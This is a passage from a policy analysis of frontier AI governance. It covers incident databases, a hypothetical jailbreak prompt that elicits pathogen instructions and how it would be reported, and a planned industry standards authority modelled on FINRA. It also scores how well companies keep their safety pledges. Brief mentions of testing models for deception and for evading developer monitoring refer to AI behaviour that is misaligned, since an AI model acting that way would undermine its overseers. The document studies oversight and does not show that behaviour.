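The OECD also runs a public database, the AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from news outlets. In 2025 the OECD planned to test the common framework by letting people submit reports directly. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions, which people review before they are added. The two organisations work together to find where their databases complement each other. Both databases include the everyday harms that the Forum's agreement leaves out, so a rights group studying discrimination would get far more from them than from the Forum.

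Neither database can replace confidential warnings. A monitor based on news coverage misses incidents that journalists don't hear about, and a flaw that companies fix quietly may never appear. The databases are more useful for finding patterns across many cases than for stopping an imminent attack.

### Following one flaw through the channels

Suppose that a Forum member finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen. Its researchers try the prompt on competitors' models and it works on several, including two from companies outside the Forum. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used it to cause harm. The company would probably act in this order:

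1. **Its own security team** blocks the prompt and searches the company's records for anyone who has used it. This is incident response, and it starts before the company fully understands the flaw.
2. **The other Forum members** receive the prompt and the test results in confidence. The flaw clearly belongs in the vulnerabilities category, but sharing is voluntary and the Forum has published no deadline.
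3. **Developers outside the Forum** hear about it only if the company contacts them itself. The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing with other frontier companies. Even a prompt warning won't fully help the developer of an open-weight model, because it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.
4. **Government authorities** probably receive nothing. Nobody has suffered harm, so the flaw doesn't meet California's definition, and it is unlikely to count as a serious incident in the EU. The company could still brief an agency voluntarily.
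5. **Public databases** come last, if at all. The flaw is a hazard by the OECD's definition, but publishing the prompt before everyone has fixed it would be reckless.

Developers and the public can file confidential reports through California's online portal, which Cal OES describes on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. But the law requires each incident report to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and this one doesn't qualify. The legislature could create a voluntary category for near misses and promise that those reports won't be used for penalties. This would address the Forum's worry about discouraging companies from sharing, and it would inform the state of problems it currently learns about from the news.

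The situation changes if someone uses the prompt before the companies fix it. The table applies if the model is available in both California and the EU, the model is large enough to fall under both laws, and the developer has signed the EU code.

| Who might be told | Flaw found, no harm | One person dies | More than 50 people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Forum members | The prompt and test results, voluntarily | The same, plus details of the attacker | The same, plus details of the attacker |
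| Developers outside the Forum | Whatever the finder chooses to send | Whatever the finder chooses to send | Whatever the finder chooses to send |
| California | Probably nothing | Probably nothing, unless more deaths are imminent | A report within 15 days, or a notice within 24 hours if the danger continues |
| EU AI Office | Probably nothing | A report within ten days | A report within ten days |
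| OECD monitor | Nothing, unless journalists find out | An entry based on news coverage | An entry based on news coverage |

The two laws differ most in the middle column. A single death caused by a person misusing a model may be reportable under the EU law but not under California's, because California's threshold for this kind of harm is more than 50 people.

In the last column, the company has to report the same event more than once. It may have to notify the police within a day and the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it must also report to the AI Office. If the attacker used two companies' models, each company must file its own reports. California can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict and the state has formally approved it. The law makes no such allowance for reports to the EU or another state,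 so those reports are duplication in the strict sense. California's form is short, so the extra writing is modest, and most of the cost probably comes from having lawyers check several definitions under pressure. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could add another set of incident rules.

The second row shows the more serious problem, which is the same however many people die. The company that found the flaw has no obligation to warn a developer outside the Forum, and California has no procedure for passing on the warning itself. The Paris Call's promise of shared alerts might eventually help its own signatories, but a small open-weight developer that has signed nothing would still depend on a competitor's goodwill. The Forum could close much of this gap by letting non-members receive urgent vulnerability warnings without paying for membership, provided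 that they agreed to the same rules on confidentiality and use.

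## Setting standards and testing frontier models

A developer warned about a dangerous capability has to test its own model for it. The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments both call for testing, but neither explains how to run a test or what counts as a bad result. Several bodies already provide some of these details, and three leading developers are planning another body.

### Who turns promises into technical practice

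| Body | What it produces | Who uses it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Technical reports on running a safety framework | Developers' safety teams | Nobody has to follow them |
| ISO and IEC | International standards | Companies that want a certificate, and their auditors | Slow to write, and no pass mark for a model |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests of particular models | The developers and US officials | Developers choose whether to take part |
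| International network of government institutes | Joint tests and shared methods | The institutes themselves | No authority over developers |

Four of the Forum's five technical reports cover the steps of running a safety framework, from setting thresholds and testing capabilities to adding safeguards and bringing in outside assessors. A company writing its first framework would find them useful because they describe methods larger developers already use. They don't give a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The Forum belongs to six competing companies, so it is unlikely to recommend a threshold that one of them would fail.

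ISO and the IEC are international organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that audit companies against it. A company that passes the audit can show its certificate to customers in many countries. But a new standard usually takes about three years, and developers replace their models several times in that period. And an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing biological risks without judging whether the test is adequate.

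CAISI tests frontier models. It is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI also helps develop standards and assesses the capabilities of foreign adversaries' models (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026).

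CAISI has no power to stop a release, but in June 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model for a time. A developer that volunteers a model for testing is therefore showing it to a department that can act on what it learns. This might make the tests more consequential or make developers more careful about what they hand over.

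The government institutes compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It started in 2024 with institutes from nine countries and the EU, under a name that included "AI Safety Institutes", and took its present name in December 2025. Its members have jointly tested the same models, including in different languages, and found that small differences in how they set up a test can change the result. This work is valuable because a score means little if institutes in different countries, such as the UK and Singapore, can't reproduce it. The Paris Call signatories are also relying on the network.

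These bodies mostly complement one another. For example, the Forum's AI Safety Fund paid for SecureBio's questions on virus research. The Forum could explain how to use the questions when setting a threshold, and CAISI could use them to test an unreleased model. The network could check whether two institutes get the same score, and an ISO auditor could check that the company recorded the result and acted on it. But none of these bodies decides what score is too high. The developer makes that decision, and the planned authority might fill this gap.

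### How the plan for a Standards Authority arose

The plan borrows from the self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a public regulator. Thomas proposed one for AI in April 2026. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal rules. Google's, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, was the closest to this model. It suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization" and cited the bodies that oversee US brokers, electricity grids and lawyers as precedents.

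The companies also had a more immediate reason to want a settled system. After the restrictions on Anthropic, the government pressed OpenAI to make significant changes before releasing a model. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published his own proposal. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a US standards body under federal oversight, with most of its money coming from industry. It would work like this:

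1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are open.
2. The developer voluntarily submits the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and for signs of deception.
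4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of release in the US.

At first, the body would design its tests in consultation with developers. Hassabis wanted it to later write its own tests and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer. He also suggested the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

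The heads of the other leading companies were already close to this position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous systems. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

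Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. The story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, they said, and President Trump had not yet seen it.

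A 4 August meeting between White House officials and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others produced a more modest result, a voluntary framework for government review of new models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the details private and that smaller developers complained.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already talking to one another before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a body based on the Hassabis proposal (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

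Nine days later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be going ahead without government oversight, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The most detailed public summary is in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. According to 李, the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public and private body, but dropped the idea after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected. It then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Stan gives a slightly different reason for dropping the order, that it lacked support inside the administration. These accounts could both be true, since the two executives' objections may have weakened that support.

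OpenAI has confirmed that the project exists, but only unnamed sources have described its name, timetable, tasks and lack of a public overseer. The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by the start of December.

The White House acted again on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a document that President Trump called an accord on "Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The document, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the US would stay with self-regulation. Meta and Nvidia both signed, so Zuckerberg and Huang may have objected more to a new regulator than to audits.

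Six companies have promised audits under the accord, so someone has to define an adequate audit, and the authority could do this. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) described the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but warned that other questions remained unanswered.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a private non-profit that regulates US brokerage firms. A firm that wants to sell securities to the public generally has to join, and members' fees pay for most of its work. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. An expelled firm usually can no longer do business with the public.

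The SEC, a federal agency, oversees FINRA. It generally must approve FINRA's rules, and it can also change them itself. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with the industry, and 10 industry governors.

Each part depends on the others. Members fear expulsion because Congress made membership compulsory, and Congress could hardly have given a private organization that much power over its members' competitors without a public agency to restrain it.

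### The planned authority compared with FINRA

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary review at first, then compulsory | Undecided |
| Public overseer | SEC | Federal government | None |
| Board | 12 public and ten industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
| Funding | Mostly members | Mostly industry | Not reported |
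| Who decides which firms are covered | Congress and the SEC | The body, through its benchmarks | The authority, through its benchmarks |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, once review is compulsory | Not set out |
| Outside appeal | SEC, then federal court | Not described | Not reported |

On this evidence, the authority would resemble FINRA mainly in being run by industry. It lacks the law and the public agency that give FINRA its power. If a member refused to delay a model that had failed a test, the authority could presumably criticise or expel the member, but the member could still release the model.

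Expulsion might still hurt a company if customers, insurers or governments insisted on the authority's approval. Large banks, for example, could refuse to buy models that an approved auditor had not examined. Such pressure takes time to build, and it may not affect a company with the best model on the market.

A well-known chief executive could give the authority credibility, but not the powers it lacks. The people reportedly under consideration for its leading posts include Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI. The working group had not approached everyone on the list, and 李's sources could not say who was still being considered.

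### Overlap with the Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's job already includes supporting standards, and three of its four founders now want a second body to do this too. The reported plans cover four main tasks, and someone is already working on each.

| Planned task | Existing work | What the authority could add |
|---|---|---|
| Support outside testing before release | Forum report on outside assessors; CAISI tests | A common minimum for every member |
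| Set rules for reporting safety and security incidents | Forum brief of May 2026; state and EU law | One form for all members |
| Define how companies carry out earlier voluntary promises | Forum reports on safety frameworks | An agreed reading of vague terms |
| Approve auditors | ISO/IEC 42006, for management systems only | Requirements for people who test models |

The last two tasks look the most useful. An authority's agreed definition of intolerable risk could replace the separate thresholds that the Seoul signatories set for themselves. Approving auditors would also fill a gap, because an auditor qualified to inspect a company's paperwork may not know how to test a model for cyberattack capabilities.

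The incident rules are harder to justify. California and the EU already define a reportable incident, and a third definition would add work unless the authority accepted a copy of the report the company sent to the regulator.

The Forum could take on these tasks, since it already has the staff, the legal agreements and half of the reports. One possible reason to create a new body instead is that it would let three companies act without waiting for the Forum's other three members. Each of the six has a director on the Forum's board, including Meta, whose chief executive reportedly helped to stop the federal plan. Money may be another reason. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, and at that rate the Forum's entire revenue for 2025 would have paid for three engineers for a year.

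According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum thought that such bodies don't necessarily solve anything, and that companies and policymakers sometimes set them up to respond to public worries about risk. The source is anonymous and may have had a stake in the Forum. But the remark has some historical support, because founders of new voluntary AI schemes have rarely closed the old ones.

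If the authority goes ahead, the simplest division of work would leave research and confidential warnings with the Forum and move binding standards to the authority. The Forum's reports would then serve as first drafts of those standards. The two bodies would complement each other, provided that the companies stopped the Forum from issuing its own standards. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would have to agree to that, and they would first want to know how much say they would have in the authority.

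### Overlap with CAISI

The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and wanted to supplement its work. 李 reports that the division of labour had not been settled.

If both bodies tested models, a developer might have to prepare the same model twice and have two sets of engineers available to answer questions in the last weeks before release. Whether this is duplication depends on whether either body would accept the other's results. The authority could adopt a single rule that a CAISI test for biological risk satisfies its own requirement. CAISI would find it harder to accept the authority's results, because a government judging a threat to national security is unlikely to rely on a laboratory that the developers own.

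There are also tests that only the government can do well. Some depend on classified knowledge of weapons and require staff with security clearances. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Running two such bodies would create two of these targets.

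A sensible split would leave national security tests to CAISI and have the authority study subjects that need no security clearance, such as whether a model evades its developer's monitoring. The authority could also pay for things CAISI can't afford, such as computing time, and let CAISI decide which questions to test.

### The case for a new body

Speed is the best argument for letting the industry write the first draft of the standards. Its engineers know what the newest models can do, and they don't have to wait for Congress. A federal agency would struggle to hire them because Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a normal regulator higher salaries and faster procedures, but observes that it never has. Congress has repeatedly given similar advantages to self-regulatory organisations in fields such as electricity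 and horse racing.

Thomas also argues that self-regulation can now be more independent of politics than a public agency. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but not the board of a private non-profit. This argument is stronger in the US than elsewhere, and it assumes that the companies on the board would not want to please the president for other reasons. They might well want to, since the government restricted releases by two of the three in the summer of 2026, though it has since lifted the restrictions.

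Agreed tests would also help companies plan, since a developer would know months ahead what its model had to pass and wouldn't have to negotiate with officials in the week of a launch. But this benefit depends on the government accepting the authority's verdict, and without a public overseer, nobody has promised that it will.

### Capture by large firms

An organisation that depends on the companies it judges may go easy on them. Nguyen and colleagues compare such an organisation to credit rating agencies, which charge the companies whose debt they rate. That arrangement damaged public trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. They add that having a majority of public governors is only a partial defence, because those governors can develop conflicts of interest over time.

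The companies' record adds to the doubt. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group ARI, states that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. ARI wants federal rules that a regulator can enforce. But the same record could also support an outside standard that binds all three companies. If they loosen their promises when acting alone, such a standard might make this harder, even if they helped to write it.

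Capture can also affect which subjects the body considers. Google's proposal limits the frontier to serious risks to national security and public safety. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A discriminatory hiring tool would fall outside the plan, just as it falls outside the Forum's warnings. A specialist body can reasonably limit its scope, but governments shouldn't treat its approval as a sign that a model is safe in every respect.

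In reply, Thomas proposes a board on which independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member companies would elect their representatives instead of each getting a seat. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. Funding would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that no developer could threaten to withdraw it.

The private authority could copy the board, but it couldn't impose the charge, since only a law can make cloud companies pay. It would probably have to start with money from its founders. A foundation could help by paying the staff who write the standards, while the companies pay for equipment. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement that would separate the writing of safety specifications from the testing and allow no industry money to fund the writing.

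### Exclusion of smaller and open-model developers

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere has an interest in the answers because it competes with all three companies, but this doesn't invalidate the questions.

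Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be part of the first round of evaluations, according to 李, though the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. They would then be at a disadvantage, because their competitors would already have written the tests. Some requirements would also suit closed models much better. For instance, a developer that has published a model's weights could not comply with a rule that it must be able to withdraw the model after release.

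Hassabis had partly anticipated this complaint. He proposed seats for open-source representatives and an exemption for all models below the frontier, which would cover most start-ups and universities. Thomas, by contrast, would exclude companies that deploy open models from the organisation and have the public supervisor write their rules. The supervisor could keep a register of open models that had passed tests at public expense, so that firms using those models wouldn't need to repeat the tests.

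That solution needs a public supervisor, and so does Thomas's definition of a frontier developer. He starts with California's computing threshold of 10^26 operations and would let only the supervisor change it, because established companies have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. The planned authority would decide for itself which developers count. It could reduce suspicion of self-interest by asking CAISI to set the threshold, or at least by publishing the benchmarks and letting outsiders challenge them.

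### No public overseer and the limits on delegation

Without an overseer, nobody outside the authority can reject a weak rule or order the authority to write a missing one. Thomas thinks a self-regulatory organisation without an overseer would write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. The best incentive to continue is a credible threat that the regulator will write the next set itself. The companies face a weaker version of this threat from California and other states, whose legislatures could act if the authority does nothing.

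Bill Gates argued in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, Stan reports. Nick Clegg, who had called for fewer overlapping initiatives when he represented Meta at Seoul, was also critical. The companies can fairly reply that they wanted federal oversight and the administration failed to provide it. If so, the choice in late 2026 was between a private body and voluntary reviews whose rules the government would not publish.

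Adding a public overseer later would raise a constitutional problem. Under the US private nondelegation doctrine, a private organisation's rules can't take legal effect unless a government body approves them. Some courts have also required that the government be able to edit the rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court found the law empowering the horse-racing authority unconstitutional because the supervising agency could not edit the authority's rules, and Congress then gave the agency that power. Giving a private body sole responsibility for enforcement would raise the same objection.

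A purely voluntary authority avoids the problem because it exercises no government power, but it has no special protection from antitrust law. Three competitors that agree on which models may be released could be accused of restricting supply, and the slowdown that Hassabis mentioned would be especially risky. Thomas therefore wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until it does, publishing standards and letting each company decide for itself would be legally safer for the authority than ordering anyone to delay a launch.

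### Rival designs

The main alternative is to build up CAISI. OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), put CAISI at the core of the federal system. This would avoid a second testing body and keep the government responsible for judging national security risks, but it would also leave testing exposed to changes of administration and to government pay scales. Thomas would combine the two ideas by turning part of CAISI into a regulator that supervises an industry body.

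His version could begin before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims. The developers would draft testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval, and the government could then buy AI only from companies that followed them. The planned authority could also submit its standards to CAISI without such an agreement. This would be an easy way to answer the complaint that nobody oversees developers, although the administration would have to be willing to take on that role.

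The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, has proposed an evaluation clearinghouse, which would collect material from those who produce it and pass it to those who need it. This would be a much lighter institution than FINRA, and because it wouldn't need to punish anyone, it would avoid most of the constitutional difficulty. It could also reduce repeated work if one laboratory's tests were available to the next. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that testers now get access at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. A clearinghouse would receive very little unless developers changed those agreements to let testers share their results.

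Any of these designs would also need to work outside the US. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body with industry funding as the judge of international standards. Google has suggested reciprocity, under which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. Developers would then not have to repeat similar tests in every market, but countries would first have to trust each other's tests. The international network's joint exercises are the closest existing basis for that trust, so the authority would do better to use the network's methods than to invent its own.

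Even a well-designed body would have to rely on imperfect tests. Models soon reach the top of a benchmark, which then no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. Evaluators often don't report how uncertain a score is, and a certificate may be out of date once the developer changes the system. An authority that approved models too confidently could do harm, because customers and governments might relax their own checks.

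## Checking whether repeated promises are kept

No public body checks whether companies keep their White House or Seoul promises, so academics and campaign groups have tried to find out, mostly from documents the companies publish. Their results show large differences between companies but don't yet show whether signing a second or third pledge makes a company behave better.

### How outsiders score a promise

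The most careful attempt is the study of the White House commitments by Wang and colleagues. One of those commitments covers rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and the authors scored it like this:

1. They split the promise into two yes-or-no items, using its own wording: one on setting up rewards and one on adding AI systems to an existing bounty programme.
2. They decided what would count as proof, and refined these criteria whenever the graders disagreed.
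3. They searched each company's blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it had chosen to publish.
4. They gave one point for adequate proof and none otherwise. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty programme but got no point, because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.
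5. Two authors graded every item separately. When they disagreed, all four authors discussed the item and settled on a score.

The two graders agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. Two people awarding points at random about half the time would agree on roughly half the items, so this result is about midway between chance and perfect agreement, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as the one to "protect children".

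The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six subject areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. An expert can mark down a weak safety test that would earn full credit on a yes-or-no item. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the experts agreed.

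### Results for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on 30 items, using evidence available by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 items, one more than Anthropic. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before that cutoff, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

| Commitment | Average score |
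|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Test models by red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The labelling score is too high, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got full marks for having nothing to label. The other half still averaged 83.9%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

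Protecting model weights was the weakest area. The study gives two figures for it, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, because Palantir gets zero in one place and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. Some of them largely didn't develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to each company's role.

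The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Size and resources could explain this gap better than the signing date, so it doesn't necessarily show that early signers were more committed. Six of the first seven now make up the Frontier Model Forum, and the seventh, Inflection AI, scored only 36.7%, below the later group's average.

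Forum members averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership counted slightly towards the score, because one item, worth 3.3 percentage points, was about belonging to a body that shares information on risks. The Forum may have helped its members to keep their promises, or it may have admitted companies that were already doing more. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, after it had signed, so their figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

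### What public evidence misses

A practice that a company keeps private gets the same score as one that doesn't exist. This is a serious problem for the White House study because only the commitment on public reporting, one of eight, required companies to publish anything, and it accounts for seven of the 30 items. On the other 23 items, a company could have kept its promise in full and still scored zero.

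This problem affects security scores most, because companies have good reasons not to describe how they would catch an employee stealing a model. A low security score is weak evidence of poor security and better evidence that the public has no way of knowing how good the security is. Even so, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed enough to score 66.7%.

Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps.

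The Future of Life Institute tries to fill some of the gaps by sending companies a questionnaire. Five of the nine replied in 2026, and for the first time xAI did not. The institute can't verify the answers, so it has to assume they are true. For example, it lists most of the policies in Anthropic's safety framework as fully implemented, based on Anthropic's own reply. An auditor with access to internal records could check such claims much better, if the company let the auditor publish the findings.

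### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company was supposed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a US watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories shortly after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled the promise in full. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, breaks down the same results as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short.

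More companies had published a framework than had met every requirement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025, the list included 12 companies: ten of the original 16, plus Magic and Nvidia, which joined the commitments later.

| Date of count | Signatories covered | With a published framework |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 20 | 12 |
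| December 2025 | 20 | 12 |
| June 2026 | 7 | 5 |

The December count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the latest to cover every signatory. None of the eight companies without a framework in March had one by December. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also notes. The Future of Life Institute checked only seven signatories in June 2026, and the two without a framework were Mistral AI and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai).

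The 12 frameworks also differ in how much of the Seoul promise they contain. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Cohere's has none. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Cohere's vice president of research told the Paris summit the company had concentrated on privacy, security and multilingual impact, while others focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks". Those are reasonable priorities for a company that sells to businesses, but they aren't the severe risks the Seoul text was about.

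A published framework is also a further promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave reasons for each of the 780 scores, which makes the grades unusually easy to challenge. A high grade means that a company has written a good policy, but someone still has to check whether its staff follow it. Vague wording makes that harder. Lisa Soder, a policy researcher at the think tank Interface, complained in Paris that the documents were full of phrases like "we may decide" to share information with governments.

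### Commitments that companies later weakened

According to the Future of Life Institute, by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute has its own position on these questions, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. Still, the companies' policies are public, so anyone can compare the old text with the new.

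METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023, including five from 2026. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the retreat on pausing in version 3.0, from February 2026. A grader who doesn't record the version could mark a company as keeping a promise that it has since rewritten.

Rewriting a framework doesn't automatically break the Seoul commitments, because the text in AGORA lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below the threshold has no exception for competition. A policy of going ahead with such a model because a rival is doing so is hard to reconcile with that promise, even if the company publishes its reasons.

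### Do repeated pledges reinforce one another?

A company that signs several pledges answers to several audiences. It might ignore a promise to the US government but still want something to show at a summit in Paris, and its safety team can use the summit as a deadline to get a document approved. On this account, repeating a promise is useful.

The Seoul deadline is the best evidence that a new promise can prompt companies to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, more than half of which had appeared in 2025. METR's list already had 12 by March, so most of the year's frameworks must have come out in the weeks around the February summit in Paris, when they were due. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had all signed the White House commitments in 2023, but published such frameworks only after promising them at Seoul.

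The September 2026 accord at the White House is a newer example. Its four commitments had no dates and, as Duball reported, no enforcement mechanism. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories agreed on deadlines in early December. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

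The opposing account is that companies choose the least demanding forum and present what they already do as a new commitment. IBM responded to the Seoul commitments by summarising its existing governance practices, without publishing a framework for severe risks. The December deadlines could produce more responses like this. An internal safety team will be nothing new at Anthropic or OpenAI, but it might be a real change at xAI, now listed under SpaceX, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

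If companies were choosing the lightest forum, they should be missing from the more demanding ones. The institute's records for the seven Seoul signatories that it covers give mixed support for this:

| Company | Seoul framework published | Hiroshima report filed | EU code signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
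| Meta | Yes | No | Declined |
| xAI | Yes | No | Safety and security chapter only |
| Mistral AI | No | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | No | No public position |

Meta fits the account fairly well. It signed the Seoul and White House commitments but refused the EU code, which is tied to a law. Mistral, by contrast, signed the EU code but left its Seoul promise unfulfilled. This may be because the code helps a European company comply with rules it faces anyway. The three leading developers sign almost everything, so they don't appear to be choosing between initiatives.

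Signing takes so little effort that companies don't need to choose between initiatives. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles within about ten weeks in late 2026. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the last of these as ten principles that grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III. Both companies are also among those that weakened their pledges to pause, so having several audiences did not prevent that.

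Repeated promises also burden companies that take them seriously. Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the Finnish developer Silo AI, told the Paris summit that voluntary commitments might bridge the gap until legislation but added another layer of complexity for practitioners.

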